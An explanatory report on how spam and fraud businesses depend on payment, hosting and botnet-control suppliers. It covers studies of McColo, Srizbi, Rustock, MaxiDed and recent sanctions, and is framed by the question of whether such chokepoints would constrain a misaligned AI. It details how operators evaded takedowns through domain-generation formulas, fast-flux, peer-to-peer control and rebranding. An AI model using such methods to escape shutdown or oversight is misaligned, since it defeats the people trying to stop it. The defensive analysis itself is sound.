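# Payment and infrastructure chokepoints in the fight against spam and fraud, and whether they would work against a misaligned AI

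## How spam and fraud earn money and where they can be cut off

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually meant to sell a product or deceive the person who opens it. Spammers run businesses that depend on suppliers. Someone who advertises pills by email needs computers to send the messages, a web address and a server for the shop, a bank that accepts card payments, and a company that ships the goods. Filters try to keep the messages out of the inbox, but since the late 2000s researchers, companies and law enforcement agencies have also targeted the suppliers. They have disconnected hosting companies, seized the machines that direct infected computers, and pressed banks to close sellers' accounts. Measurements from these attempts show how much the spam fell and how quickly the spammers recovered. They are also relevant to the newer question of whether a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues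 goals its developers and users did not intend) would depend on outside suppliers in a similar way.

### From email to envelope

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) divides a spam sale into three stages. The first, advertising, covers everything that puts a link in front of a potential customer. The second, click support, is the machinery that turns a click into a working shop page. It includes a domain name, which a company called a registrar sells; a name server, which translates the domain name into a machine's numerical address; and a web server, which holds or relays the shop's pages. The third, realization, consists of payment and delivery.

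The researchers followed one order through the whole chain. On October 27, 2010, a network of infected computers known as Grum sent out an email headed "VIAGRA Official Site", with a picture of tablets and their prices. The picture linked to a .ru domain that someone had registered with a Russian registrar nine days earlier. The name server was in China and the web server in Brazil, and the page was the storefront of "Pharmacy Express", a brand of a Russian business called Mailien. At checkout the browser moved to a payment page on a machine in Turkey. The buyer's card-issuing bank then transferred the money to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan, the shop's acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. Ten days later a blister pack of tablets arrived in an envelope whose postal markings showed a supplier in Chennai, India.

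The seller had a reason to deliver, because a shop that took the money and sent nothing would lose repeat customers. Buyers would also ask their banks to reverse the charges, which would endanger the shop's standing with its payment providers.

This one sale used machines and companies in six countries, which makes it hard for any single police force to pursue everyone involved. But if any one link fails, for example because the domain does not resolve or the card payment does not clear, the sale fails and no one earns anything from it.

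### Botnets and control servers

Grum was a botnet, a large set of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The computers take their instructions from a control server, also called a command-and-control server.

*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes how one spam botnet worked. In August 2010 hosting companies gave the researchers access to 16 servers belonging to the operators of Cutwail, then one of the largest spam botnets. A newly infected machine received the spam program and a list of control servers. It contacted one of them and downloaded a message template, a list of email addresses, a dictionary for making up sender names, and a settings file. It then composed a slightly different message for each address, sent the batch, and reported how many messages had got through.

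About 121,000 infected machines were online on an average day, while the researchers had traced only 30 control servers. The infected machines were also cheap to replace. On a private forum for spammers, sellers offered to install a buyer's software on a thousand computers for about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States.

Cutwail's operators rented out the botnet with a web interface, an instruction manual and a support team. Many of their clients sold nothing. Stone-Gross and colleagues counted 16 instances of phishing (emails that imitate a trusted company to obtain passwords), six of spreading malicious software and two of advertising pharmaceuticals. Like a pill seller, a phisher needs sending machines and usually a web server, but does not need an acquiring bank. At the last stage, the phisher needs a way to move stolen money, and some Cutwail messages recruited "money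 mules", people who pass it through their own accounts.

### Affiliate programs

Spammers who sell goods rarely run the store themselves. They bring customers to an affiliate program, a business that supplies the storefront, takes the payment, arranges delivery, and pays the spammers a commission. Commissions were typically 30–50% of each sale, according to Levchenko and colleagues. The model flourished in Russia, where such a program is called a *partnerka*. In *The partnerka* (2009), Samosseiko put their number in the hundreds.

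Much is known about the finances of these programs because two rival groups of operators hacked each other and leaked the results. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the records of three pharmacy programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which covered more than $185 million in sales. The division of labor between spammers and programs suited both. A spammer whose program closed could send the same traffic to another one. The program avoided direct exposure to the crimes involved in sending spam and paid only for advertising that produced a sale. Most affiliates earned very little; the top 10% brought in 75–90% of revenue.

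The programs kept only a small share of their revenue. RX-Promotion took in $7.8 million between March and September 2010. It spent 38% of that on commissions, 18% on goods and shipping, 13% on payment processing, and another 13% on overheads. The owners kept about 16%. Domains and servers together took just over 2% of revenue, less than a fifth of what the program paid for payment processing. This difference suggests that payment processors were scarcer than suppliers of domains and servers.

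### What a million messages earn

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found a way to measure how much money spam brings in without sending any spam of their own. They used the Storm botnet, which had three levels. Worker machines sent the messages, proxy machines relayed instructions to them, and a handful of master servers issued the instructions. The master servers were typically rented from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints about what their customers do.

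The researchers let Storm infect eight machines in their laboratory, which became proxies that relayed its instructions. The researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copy of the pharmacy site. Recipients got the same spam they would have got anyway, but with a harmless link. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking the checkout button returned an error page. The team counted each of these clicks as a sale. The pharmacy campaign ran through their proxies for 26 days in March and April 2008.

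| Stage | Count | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.08 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 carts totaled $2,731.88, a little over $100 a day. But the proxies handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. If it had been active every day, it would have earned about $3.5 million a year.

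These numbers are rough, and the researchers warned against applying them to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 19 to 40. Some people who clicked on checkout might never have paid, but the experiment also could not capture repeat orders, which the leaked records later showed were an important source of income for established programs.

Even so, the margin must have been tiny. Revenue came to $7.86 per million messages, and if the affiliate program took half, the spammer kept $3.93. Hiring someone else to send a million messages then cost a little under $80, about twenty times as much, so a spammer who did that would have lost money on every batch. This holds even at the top of the plausible range for sales.

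Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues favored the explanation that the botnet's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid little beyond the wages of two or three good programmers. The campaign's target addresses were spread across email providers in almost the same proportions as the addresses Storm targeted to recruit new machines, a job that only the operators would have done.

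Renting a botnet in bulk was another way for spammers to cover their costs. The forum that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied had a retail price of $100–$500 per million messages, but large customers could rent a botnet able to send 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or $3.33 per million at full use. If those messages earned what Storm's did, a spammer on a 50% commission would make a profit of 60 cents per million, which an 18% rise in the rent would wipe out. A spammer on a 40% commission would lose money even without the rise. The rent and revenue figures come from different botnets two years apart, so the exact margin means little, but it matters that the margin is small. An extra cost of one thousandth of a cent per message would have added $3,476 to the cost of the campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured, more than its total revenue.

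### Filters and chokepoints

Filters blocked spam very well but did not end it, even with margins like these. In the same experiment, Gmail let about 68 pharmacy messages per million through to the inboxes of the test accounts, and Hotmail let through none.

A filter acts on one message at a time, and sending another costs the spammer almost nothing. When mail providers began to block the addresses of known spam senders, spammers moved to botnets, whose addresses change constantly. When filters began to examine the text, spammers wrote software to vary it, and they sent more. The Cutwail botnet's control servers ran SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, so that clients could adjust a message until it passed. Public blacklists caught 90% of Cutwail's infected machines within about 18 hours of their coming online, but the operators bought new ones. The shop, the domain and the bank account stayed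 in place throughout. Still, filtering is much of the reason so few messages produce a sale, which leaves the business more exposed to any other cost.

A supplier is a different kind of target, because its loss can stop every sale that runs through it. Whether the loss hurts for long depends on the supplier. A chokepoint is a supplier or service that many attackers depend on, that has few substitutes, and that is slow or costly to replace. This amounts to two tests. One is concentration: how few suppliers serve how much of the trade. The other is switching cost, which is the money, time and lost income an attacker bears in replacing a supplier that has been cut off. Levchenko and colleagues expressed the damage as a sum:

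**business impact = replacement cost + income lost during replacement**

A defender would weigh this against the effort the intervention takes. The researchers could not put exact values on every term, so they relied on differences large enough to outweigh the gaps in their data.

Domain registration shows why concentration alone is not enough. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains in their data. But there were roughly 900 other accredited registrars to choose from, and a domain bought in bulk often cost less than a dollar. Earlier attempts to press registrars had shown that spammers simply moved. Hosting was similar. One Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers, yet thousands of others offered the same service, with virtual servers from $30 a month. (Cutting off an entire hosting company, as happened to McColo in 2008, takes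 out many customers' servers at once.)

Card payments passed both tests. Only Visa and Mastercard reached most of spam's Western customers, and few banks would knowingly serve such sellers. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. To take card payments, a seller needed a merchant account, and opening a new one took days or weeks because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor had to run checks. Some middlemen lent out their own accounts, but the researchers found none who could provide one in less than five days.

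Suppose Storm's pharmacy campaign, which earned an estimated $9,500 on an active day, lost its web server and had another running within an hour. It would delay or lose about $400 in sales and pay $30 for the new server. If it lost its only merchant account and needed five days to get another, it would lose $47,500 in sales, plus any setup fees. A seller with a second account open at another bank could switch at once and lose far less, so the damage depends on the seller's preparations as well as on which service it loses.

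In 2010, RX-Promotion lost its payment processing for controlled drugs, such as the painkiller oxycodone. Its sales fell, it incurred large fines, and the average commission it paid rose because the drugs it could still sell carried higher rates. McCoy and colleagues found that the program made a net loss in at least one month of that period, compared with a net profit of more than 30% of revenue in its best month.

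## Disconnecting a hosting company: McColo and its successors

A single web server is easy to replace, but a hosting company that rents out hundreds of them depends on its own suppliers. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbors which blocks of numerical addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. A small hosting company has few neighbors and pays one or more larger networks, called upstream providers, to carry its traffic and spread its announcements. If all of them stop, the rest of the internet has no route to the company's addresses. Its servers keep running with their data intact, but they can't send or receive traffic over the internet.

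To cut a company off in this way, the upstream provider only has to stop serving it, which requires no court order or access to the building.

### Atrivo

An early target was Atrivo, a San Francisco company also called Intercage. Spamhaus ranked it in *Another one bytes the dust* as the largest US host of botnet control servers and similar machinery. Spamhaus publishes blocklists of addresses, which mail providers use to refuse spam, and it used one to pressure Atrivo's suppliers.

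By mid-September 2008 Atrivo had only one upstream provider left, a small firm called Pacific Internet Exchange. Spamhaus then blocklisted 1,024 of that firm's own addresses. On the night of September 20 the firm disconnected Atrivo, and Spamhaus cut the listing to a single address. Atrivo's owner complained about this on a network operators' mailing list (Kacperski, 2008, *Atrivo/Intercage*). Kacperski also suspected that NTT, a much larger network, had pressured Pacific Internet Exchange.

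The isolation lasted about three days. Ferguson (2008), in the same *Atrivo/Intercage* discussion, warned that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved to other networks. By September 23 Atrivo had a new upstream provider, UnitedLayer (Wall and Ferguson, 2008, *YAY! Re: Atrivo/Intercage*). Spamhaus dates the company's shutdown to October. Many of the control servers Atrivo had hosted turned up at McColo, another Californian company.

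### McColo goes offline

McColo rented out servers in a San Jose data center and was run from Moscow. Its customers included fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse, and the operators of several major botnets. Spamhaus and others had complained about it for years without result. McColo had about 3,000 IP addresses and two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric.

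Brian Krebs, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, spent four months gathering evidence on McColo from security companies, then showed it to McColo's two internet providers (Claburn, 2008, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*). They cut McColo off on November 11, 2008. Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure explained in CRN's *ISP McColo Shut Down After Connection Found To Spammers* that "we don't want that on our network."

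Spam fell as soon as McColo was disconnected. The company had hosted the control servers of three botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reported an estimate by the security company Marshal8e6 that the three together sent nearly 70% of the world's spam. The infected computers still worked, but they could no longer receive instructions.

On Saturday, November 15, McColo came back online for a few hours. A bandwidth reseller, apparently unaware of the news, had connected it to the San Jose node of Telia, a European network. Infected machines began sending spam again until Telia canceled the route. The botnet operators could use the reconnection to point their machines at new control servers, but each machine had to make contact itself. Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* reports that the operators of one botnet reached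 only part of it because many of the computers were off at the time.

Disconnecting McColo also had drawbacks for the defenders. Spamhaus assumed that it had set back any police investigation of McColo's customers. Spamhaus also expected the gangs to send out more malicious software, since they would need newly infected machines that took instructions from addresses outside McColo.

### How Srizbi came back

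Srizbi was the sending arm of Reactor Mailer, a spam service that a company called Elphisoft rented to clients. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, estimated its size from two samples: the infected machines that contacted mail servers at the University of Wisconsin, and those that contacted a company in Tokyo. If the samples are independent, the total is roughly

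**machines seen in Wisconsin × machines seen in Tokyo ÷ machines seen in both**

In April 2008, Elphisoft ran an estimated 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day from at least 25 leased servers, all at McColo and all on the same block of addresses. Stern (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, called this concentration a critical error. Nothing in the hosting market had forced Elphisoft to keep its servers in one place. McColo was a chokepoint largely because its customers had chosen to put so many of their servers there.

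Losing contact with the infected machines was the serious loss, but Srizbi's programmers had prepared for it. When an infected machine could not reach its usual server, it used a formula to generate random-looking domain names, such as qpqduqud.com, and tried them in turn. The formula produced four new names a day. The operators also knew the formula, so they only had to register one of the names and point it at a new server.

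Researchers at the security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the names first. After about two weeks, they decided they could no longer afford to continue, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). The operators promptly registered names with a Russian registrar and set up new control servers, most of them in Estonia. Roughly 100,000 infected machines were able to connect over about 13 hours, and they received a template for Russian-language spam, probably as a test. The Estonian servers then went offline in a takedown that FireEye would not discuss in detail, but one server in Frankfurt was still running.

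Accounts differ on how far Srizbi recovered after that. Stern, of the email security company Cisco IronPort, found that by early February 2009 spam was back at its old level and Srizbi was again sending 60% of it. Mori and colleagues saw a much weaker return at the Tokyo company, where Srizbi's share of spam had been 30–45% in the spring and summer of 2008 and was only 2–8% in early 2009. In their data, the older and more widespread version of Srizbi vanished on the day of the disconnection, and only a newer version, in circulation since late October, came back. If that pattern held elsewhere, Elphisoft had permanently lost a large part of its network.

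Microsoft ended Srizbi by adding it to its malicious software removal tool in February 2009. The tool cleaned nearly all the remaining infected machines within weeks, and Stern saw no attempt by Elphisoft to recover them.

### How much spam disappeared

Reports of the immediate fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus reported about 60%, Stern two-thirds, and Marshal8e6 70%. Spamhaus thought the range was too wide to reflect real differences between mail providers and attributed the low figures to where people had counted. Many providers check the sender's address against a blocklist before they accept a message. Someone who counts only accepted messages misses most botnet spam, so they record only a small fall when it stops.

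Suppose, as a made-up example, that senders direct 100 spam messages at a provider each day, 80 from botnets and 20 from elsewhere. The provider's blocklist stops 90% of the botnet messages and none of the others, so 28 messages reach the next filter. If disconnecting a hosting company removes 60 of the botnet messages, attempted spam falls by 60%, but the next filter still receives 22 messages, only 21% fewer than before.

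Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, looked for this effect in the records of a UK internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider first applied rules that took little computation, such as refusing mail from addresses on a Spamhaus blocklist or from machines that did not follow the technical standards for email, and then passed the rest to a filter that examined the content. Clayton counted the messages at each stage from October 6 to November 24, 2008, about five weeks before the disconnection and just under two weeks after it. Legitimate mail held steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so the fall in spam was not part of a general fall in email.

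Spam dropped sharply, and most of its large swings from day to day went with it. Two rules that the provider applied to only some of its customers lost much of their work:

- Messages to addresses that did not exist had reached 900,000 on some days. Afterwards there were about 50,000 a day.
- Messages from blocklisted senders fell by proportionately more than spam as a whole.

Much of the missing spam was therefore the kind that the provider had already been discarding with little effort. The evidence on blocklists is thin, though, covering few customers and only the first half of November, because the provider was adjusting the rule. Across all the provider's customers, the rules that took little effort to run had caught between 32% and 56% of each day's spam before the disconnection and a steady 43% afterwards, near the middle of the earlier range.

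A message that a blocklist stops cannot lead to a sale, so a 60% fall in attempted spam may have reduced spammers' sales by much less. None of these studies measured sales.

The fall in spam also varied from place to place. Mori and colleagues found reductions of roughly 40–50% at the Tokyo company and at a small site on a research network. By April 2009 spam at the research site was almost back to its old level, but the company was still receiving less than before in early May, six months after the disconnection. Excluding Srizbi's messages, the company had received 12 to 14 million spam messages a month in the spring and summer of 2008, and it received 10 to 13 million a month in early 2009. Most of the reduction there was probably Srizbi spam that other botnets had not yet replaced.

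### Shorter and shorter recoveries

Worldwide, other senders did replace the lost spam. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), which drew on a filtering service for more than 50,000 businesses, found that spam returned to its old level in the second half of March 2009, about four months after the disconnection. Stern's figures show a full recovery by early February and a second fall after Microsoft's clean-up. The two companies filtered mail for different customers, so the date of recovery is approximate.

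Later disconnections reduced spam for less time. When the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, spam rebounded in less than a month. When Real Host, another hosting company, went down, spam rebounded in two days. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) described these as diminishing returns. The recovery times are hard to compare, because Google did not report how far spam fell in either case, and a small fall takes less time to make up than a large one.

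Still, operators seem to have learned from McColo. Within days of the disconnection, Spamhaus saw some control servers moving to Russia, closer to the people who ran them. An analyst at Marshal8e6 expected operators to spread their servers among many hosts, or to let infected machines pass instructions to one another. By March 2009 Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less, or were holding back to avoid drawing attention to a new provider. Such precautions would mean somewhat less spam or somewhat more work for an operator, but disconnecting a single hosting company could then no longer silence a whole botnet. Google reported that defenders turned to targeting the botnets themselves.

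### From bulletproof networks to disposable servers

McColo was easy to identify because so much of the abuse came from one small network. Later bulletproof hosts stopped running their own networks. They rented servers from ordinary hosting companies and resold them, which hid the abuse among legitimate traffic.

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) is a study of MaxiDed, a major bulletproof host. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police seized MaxiDed's servers and arrested two men. Dutch investigators then gave the researchers access to its database, which held more than seven years of orders, prices and payments.

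MaxiDed was an online marketplace where fourteen outside merchants offered servers from legitimate hosting companies, and it kept 20% of each sale. Each offer specified the kinds of abuse the merchant would tolerate, such as spamming software or counterfeit pharmacies. Customers did not know the merchants existed.

The researchers searched this supply chain for chokepoints and found few. The merchants had used 394 legitimate hosting companies. Fifteen of these housed half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but hundreds of other companies could take their place. The fifteen do not seem to have offered anything unique, since only five of them supplied both of the leading merchants. There was also plenty of spare supply, since customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer.

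Those two merchants made 70% of the sales, so they were a better target, but outsiders had little chance of identifying them. When the researchers checked a sample of servers against public address records, only 24% of the records listed anyone other than the big hosting company, and none listed MaxiDed. Payment was also a weak point early on, when most of the money came through a single service, WebMoney, but MaxiDed later added Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

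Shutting down individual servers at MaxiDed did little damage because its customers, unlike McColo's, did not rely on their servers staying online. They paid in advance and bore the risk of losing a server, so they rented for short periods. The median lease was 31 days for the riskiest uses, compared with 91 days for ordinary servers, and a customer who lost such a high-risk server early lost a median of six days' use. Replacements were affordable, with a median price of $146 a month for a dedicated server on which abuse was allowed, against $95 for one on which it was not.

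Noroozian and colleagues thought MaxiDed's finances were a more promising target. The company made a profit of about $280,000 over seven years on revenue of $3.4 million, before wages and office costs, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. They argued that even a small increase in its costs might have made the business unsustainable. However, the same owners ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material and made a profit of about $4.4 million. DepFile ran on servers for which they never paid MaxiDed, so they had both the money and a reason to keep MaxiDed going at a loss.

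The remaining option was to take down the whole marketplace, as the police did. That is hard to do often, because it can take a long investigation. In this case, investigators had tapped one of MaxiDed's servers for more than two years. Even after the takedown, the merchants could move to another marketplace.

### Sanctions on hosting companies

Governments have used sanctions more since 2025. US sanctions freeze any assets a company has under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with it. A sanctioned hosting company can lose its upstream providers, server suppliers and payment services at the same time, if those businesses are subject to US law or choose to comply.

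In early 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that it accused of supporting ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Nearly five months later, it sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host (The Hacker News, 2025).

Aeza began to work around the sanctions less than three weeks after they took effect on July 1. On July 20, the security company Silent Push detected blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to a network run by Hypercore, a British company. According to the Treasury, Aeza was rebranding to hide its links to the new infrastructure. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as well in November 2025, about four months after Aeza had started using its network (Security Affairs, *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*).

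The same November announcement covered Media Land, a Russian host whose director, Aleksandr Volosovik, was known on criminal forums as "yalishanda". The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia acted together against it. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found, from a week of traffic data in late January 2026, that the network was still in use two months after the announcement.

Volosovik's business ran into serious trouble only in April 2026, and the likely cause was a criminal case in Russia. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that customers complained the service had been down for days, a leading forum banned Volosovik, and a court record showed that a Moscow court had ordered house arrest in a payment fraud case.

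Even this did not shut the infrastructure down. Volosovik had offered a "fast-flux" service, which keeps changing the machine that a domain name leads to, so that blocking any one address achieves little. Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 customer domains that ran through 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. By June, 801 of the domains were no longer active, but criminals often use domains only briefly, so some would have disappeared anyway. Of the 1,439 domains that were still active, 1,156, or 80%, still led to machines that Intel 471 associated with Volosovik.

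Cloudflare, a large and legitimate American company, was the most common destination for customers who left, with 84 domains. New bulletproof services were also available, including one from a person who had allegedly resold Volosovik's service and now advertised better uptime at the going price. Intel 471 expects the market to fragment further as small, less experienced hosts take over the old ones' customers. Each new host may be easier to disrupt but would account for less of the trade.

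In July 2026, the European Union also sanctioned Volosovik, and US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of him and two colleagues. That month the Treasury also sanctioned First VPN Service, which helped ransomware groups hide their locations. European police had already taken down the company's infrastructure in May, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

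In October 2026 the FBI seized the main domain of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reported a calculation by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit money flowing to the bulletproof hosts it tracked that year. This was the largest share among dozens of hosts, but far smaller than McColo's share of spam in 2008. Virtualine had traded under at least five other names. TRM Labs cautioned that the seizure made the service harder for customers to find and reach, but did not prove that its operators had stopped work or that customers had lost their servers.

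## Seizing a botnet's control servers: Rustock and later takedowns

A botnet operator who spreads control servers across many ordinary hosting companies can lose any one server and keep operating. To shut down such a botnet, defenders have to find each server, take them all offline at the same time, and stop the infected machines from finding new ones.

### How infected machines find a control server

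The simplest method is to use fixed addresses. The malware contains the addresses of one or more control servers, and the infected machine contacts them in turn. Criminals still use this method. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that every copy of the password-stealing program StealC contains the full web address of its control server. If a machine has only fixed addresses, its operator loses control of it once all of them stop responding.

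Domain names are more flexible, because the infected machine looks up a name and the operator can point that name at a new server whenever the old one disappears. A defender therefore has to take over the name as well as the server, through either the registrar or the registry, the organization that runs a whole ending such as .com. The defender can then point the name at a "sinkhole", a server that accepts connections from the infected machines but sends them no commands. The sinkhole also records where the connections come from, so that internet providers can warn the machines' owners.

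Seizing a botnet's domains depends on honest registrars. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues recount in *Beheading Hydras* (2013) that defenders took the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, and that the botnet's operators then bribed a registrar to return them.

Malware often has a backup for when its usual addresses fail. Some programs carry a spare list of domains, and others generate domain names from a formula, as Srizbi did. Later versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, generated 50,000 names a day. A coalition of companies and domain authorities worked out the formula and registered each day's names in advance.

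In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines store one another's addresses and pass instructions among themselves, so there may be no central server or domain to seize. Defenders have to join the network and disrupt it from inside, for example by feeding the machines false addresses. Such botnets are harder to build and manage, which is probably why most operators in 2013 still relied on domain names, according to Nadji and colleagues.

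A more recent method is to post the control server's location on public sites. Acreed, a password stealer first seen in 2025, finds its server through profile pages on the gaming site Steam and entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can edit. SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen login data from criminal sources, says in *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t* that this makes the servers harder to trace and seize.

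A takedown has to close all of the operator's routes to the infected machines at nearly the same time. If one route still works, the operator can use it to send the machines new software with a new list of addresses, which restores the other routes.

### Rustock and Operation b107

Rustock had been sending spam since January 2006, mostly for online pharmacies, and had survived the loss of its servers at McColo. By 2011 its operators were avoiding bulletproof hosts. According to The Register's *RUSTOCK TAKEDOWN*, they paid at least $10,000 a month for control servers in the United States, mostly at small companies that did not know what they were hosting. The infected machines' messages to these servers looked like web forum posts. Alex Lanstein of FireEye, the company that had registered Srizbi's backup domains, considered this camouflage the main reason Rustock lasted more than five years.

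Krebs on Security (2011) calculated from FireEye's records that a Rustock control server stayed online for 251 days on average. Sixteen of the servers were at Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, whose chief technology officer said he had never heard of Rustock. Spamhaus and Shadowserver, another group that reports abuse to network owners, replied that they had sent the company several reports in the previous six months.

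Rustock's rent of $10,000 a month was tiny for the volume of spam it sent. Shortly before the takedown it was sending 13.82 billion messages a day, which puts the rent at about 2.4 cents per million messages. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $7.86 per million in 2008. If Rustock earned anything similar, even a tenfold rise in its hosting costs would hardly have mattered. Losing contact with the infected machines would have done far more damage.

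Microsoft had taken down a smaller botnet, Waledac, in February 2010 by persuading a court to give it 276 domain names. This would not have been enough for Rustock, because its malware contained the numerical addresses of its control servers. Microsoft needed to seize the servers themselves before the operators could react.

Microsoft's lawyers relied on the Lanham Act, the American trademark law that companies use against counterfeit handbags and pirated DVDs. In some circumstances the law lets a company seize infringing goods without warning and argue the case at a hearing a few days later. Rustock's spam used Microsoft's trademarks in fake lotteries and Pfizer's in advertisements for Viagra. Pfizer's investigators followed the links and bought the pills. Microsoft sued the unknown operators in a federal court in Washington State, arguing that it could seize the control servers' hard drives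 as evidence because they would hold message templates containing these trademarks. The judge agreed to the seizures.

On March 16, 2011, after months of preparation, US marshals arrived at hosting companies with Microsoft's staff and forensic specialists. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* describes seizures from five companies in seven cities, including Kansas City, Scranton and Seattle. Upstream providers also cut off the addresses written into the malware, so the operators could not put new servers at those addresses.

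Almost all the control servers were in the United States. Dutch police helped with the part of the network that was abroad. To close the backup routes:

- The court gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 domain names that infected machines might have tried.
- Microsoft bought further names that no one had yet registered.
- China's national computer emergency team blocked the registration of Chinese domains that Rustock could have used.

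Security researchers also suspected that Rustock could generate new domain names. On the day of the seizures, Krebs on Security (2011) reported a theory that it did so partly from headlines on popular websites. Defenders could not have calculated such names far ahead, because the headlines did not exist yet. Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich said that buying domains could become very expensive even for a short period, and the company asked registrars and registries to help it avoid the cost.

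Rustock's output collapsed at 14:45 GMT. An anti-spam activist in Ottawa who normally saw it send one to two thousand messages a second now saw one or two. Accounts differ on how many servers went offline. The Register describes a core network of about 26, while Krebs gives a total of more than 100.

### How much Rustock's loss achieved

Worldwide spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to about 33 billion within a week, according to figures from the security company Symantec in eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). The drop of about 19 billion was larger than Rustock's own 13.82 billion, so some of it must have had another cause, such as ordinary daily variation.

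Spam fell by only about 2% over the whole of March, but that figure understates the takedown's effect because Rustock was still running for the first half of the month. Symantec also found that other botnets had increased their output. Bagle, now the largest, sent 8.31 billion messages a day, about 60% of what Rustock had been sending, and many of them were also for pharmacies. But Symantec described Bagle's output as very consistent, so not all of those messages were replacements for Rustock's.

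The takedown had a clearer effect on the infected machines. Rustock's domains now led to Microsoft's sinkholes, where the company could count the IP addresses of machines that connected. Brewster reports in *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half* that known infections fell from 1,601,619 addresses in March to 702,860 in June, a 56% drop. In India, where Rustock was most common, they fell 69%. The number of addresses can differ from the number of computers, since a home connection may use several addresses over time. Microsoft estimated that the botnet had about a million machines.

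Some of this decline would have happened without any clean-up, as people replaced their computers or reinstalled their operating systems. Botnet operators normally replace lost machines by infecting more, but Rustock's operators could no longer direct even the ones they had. Internet providers were also helping customers remove the malware. Microsoft said Rustock infections were falling faster than Waledac's had over a similar period the year before.

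### Scoring takedowns

A fall in spam measures a takedown's effect only indirectly, and it can't be used for botnets that don't send spam. Nadji and colleagues instead looked for domains that defenders had missed, using records from a large North American internet provider. The records showed how often the provider's customers had looked up each domain name and what numerical address it had led to.

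They began with the domains that Microsoft had targeted in a takedown and found the servers those domains had used in the preceding week. They then listed all the other domains that had led to the same servers, leaving out very popular websites. Within this larger group, they picked out the domains that known malware had contacted and those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious. For each group they calculated:

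**improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the group ÷ median daily lookups of the domains taken down**

A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed domains that infected machines were still using. The researchers calculated this ratio for three of Microsoft's operations. For Kelihos, a spam botnet, and for a group of botnets built with the Zeus malware kit, they used the domains named in the court order as the point of comparison. For 3322.org, a service that let people create addresses under its own domain, they used the domains that Microsoft sent to a sinkhole.

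| Takedown | Known malware domains | Probably malicious domains | All domains on the same servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 654.9 |

The researchers judged the Kelihos takedown largely successful because lookups of its known domains stopped almost at once. But new versions of Kelihos soon appeared, and the malware's peer-to-peer backup may have helped the operators return.

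In the Zeus case, Microsoft redirected many more domains than the court order listed. Some seem to have come from a sinkhole that another group of defenders was already running, and redirecting them interfered with that group's work. Nadji and colleagues blamed poor coordination and a lack of oversight.

The operation against 3322.org was the least complete. Microsoft took over the whole domain to stop a botnet called Nitol, which used addresses under it. But the operation did not take over malicious domains outside 3322.org that sent traffic to the same servers.

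The largest ratios exaggerate what Microsoft missed, because innocent websites can share a server with malware. Seizing every domain on the servers connected with 3322.org would have affected nearly 21 million more lookups a day than Microsoft's sinkhole did. The researchers called this the "nuclear" option and recommended a narrower list of domains where the harm to bystanders would be too great.

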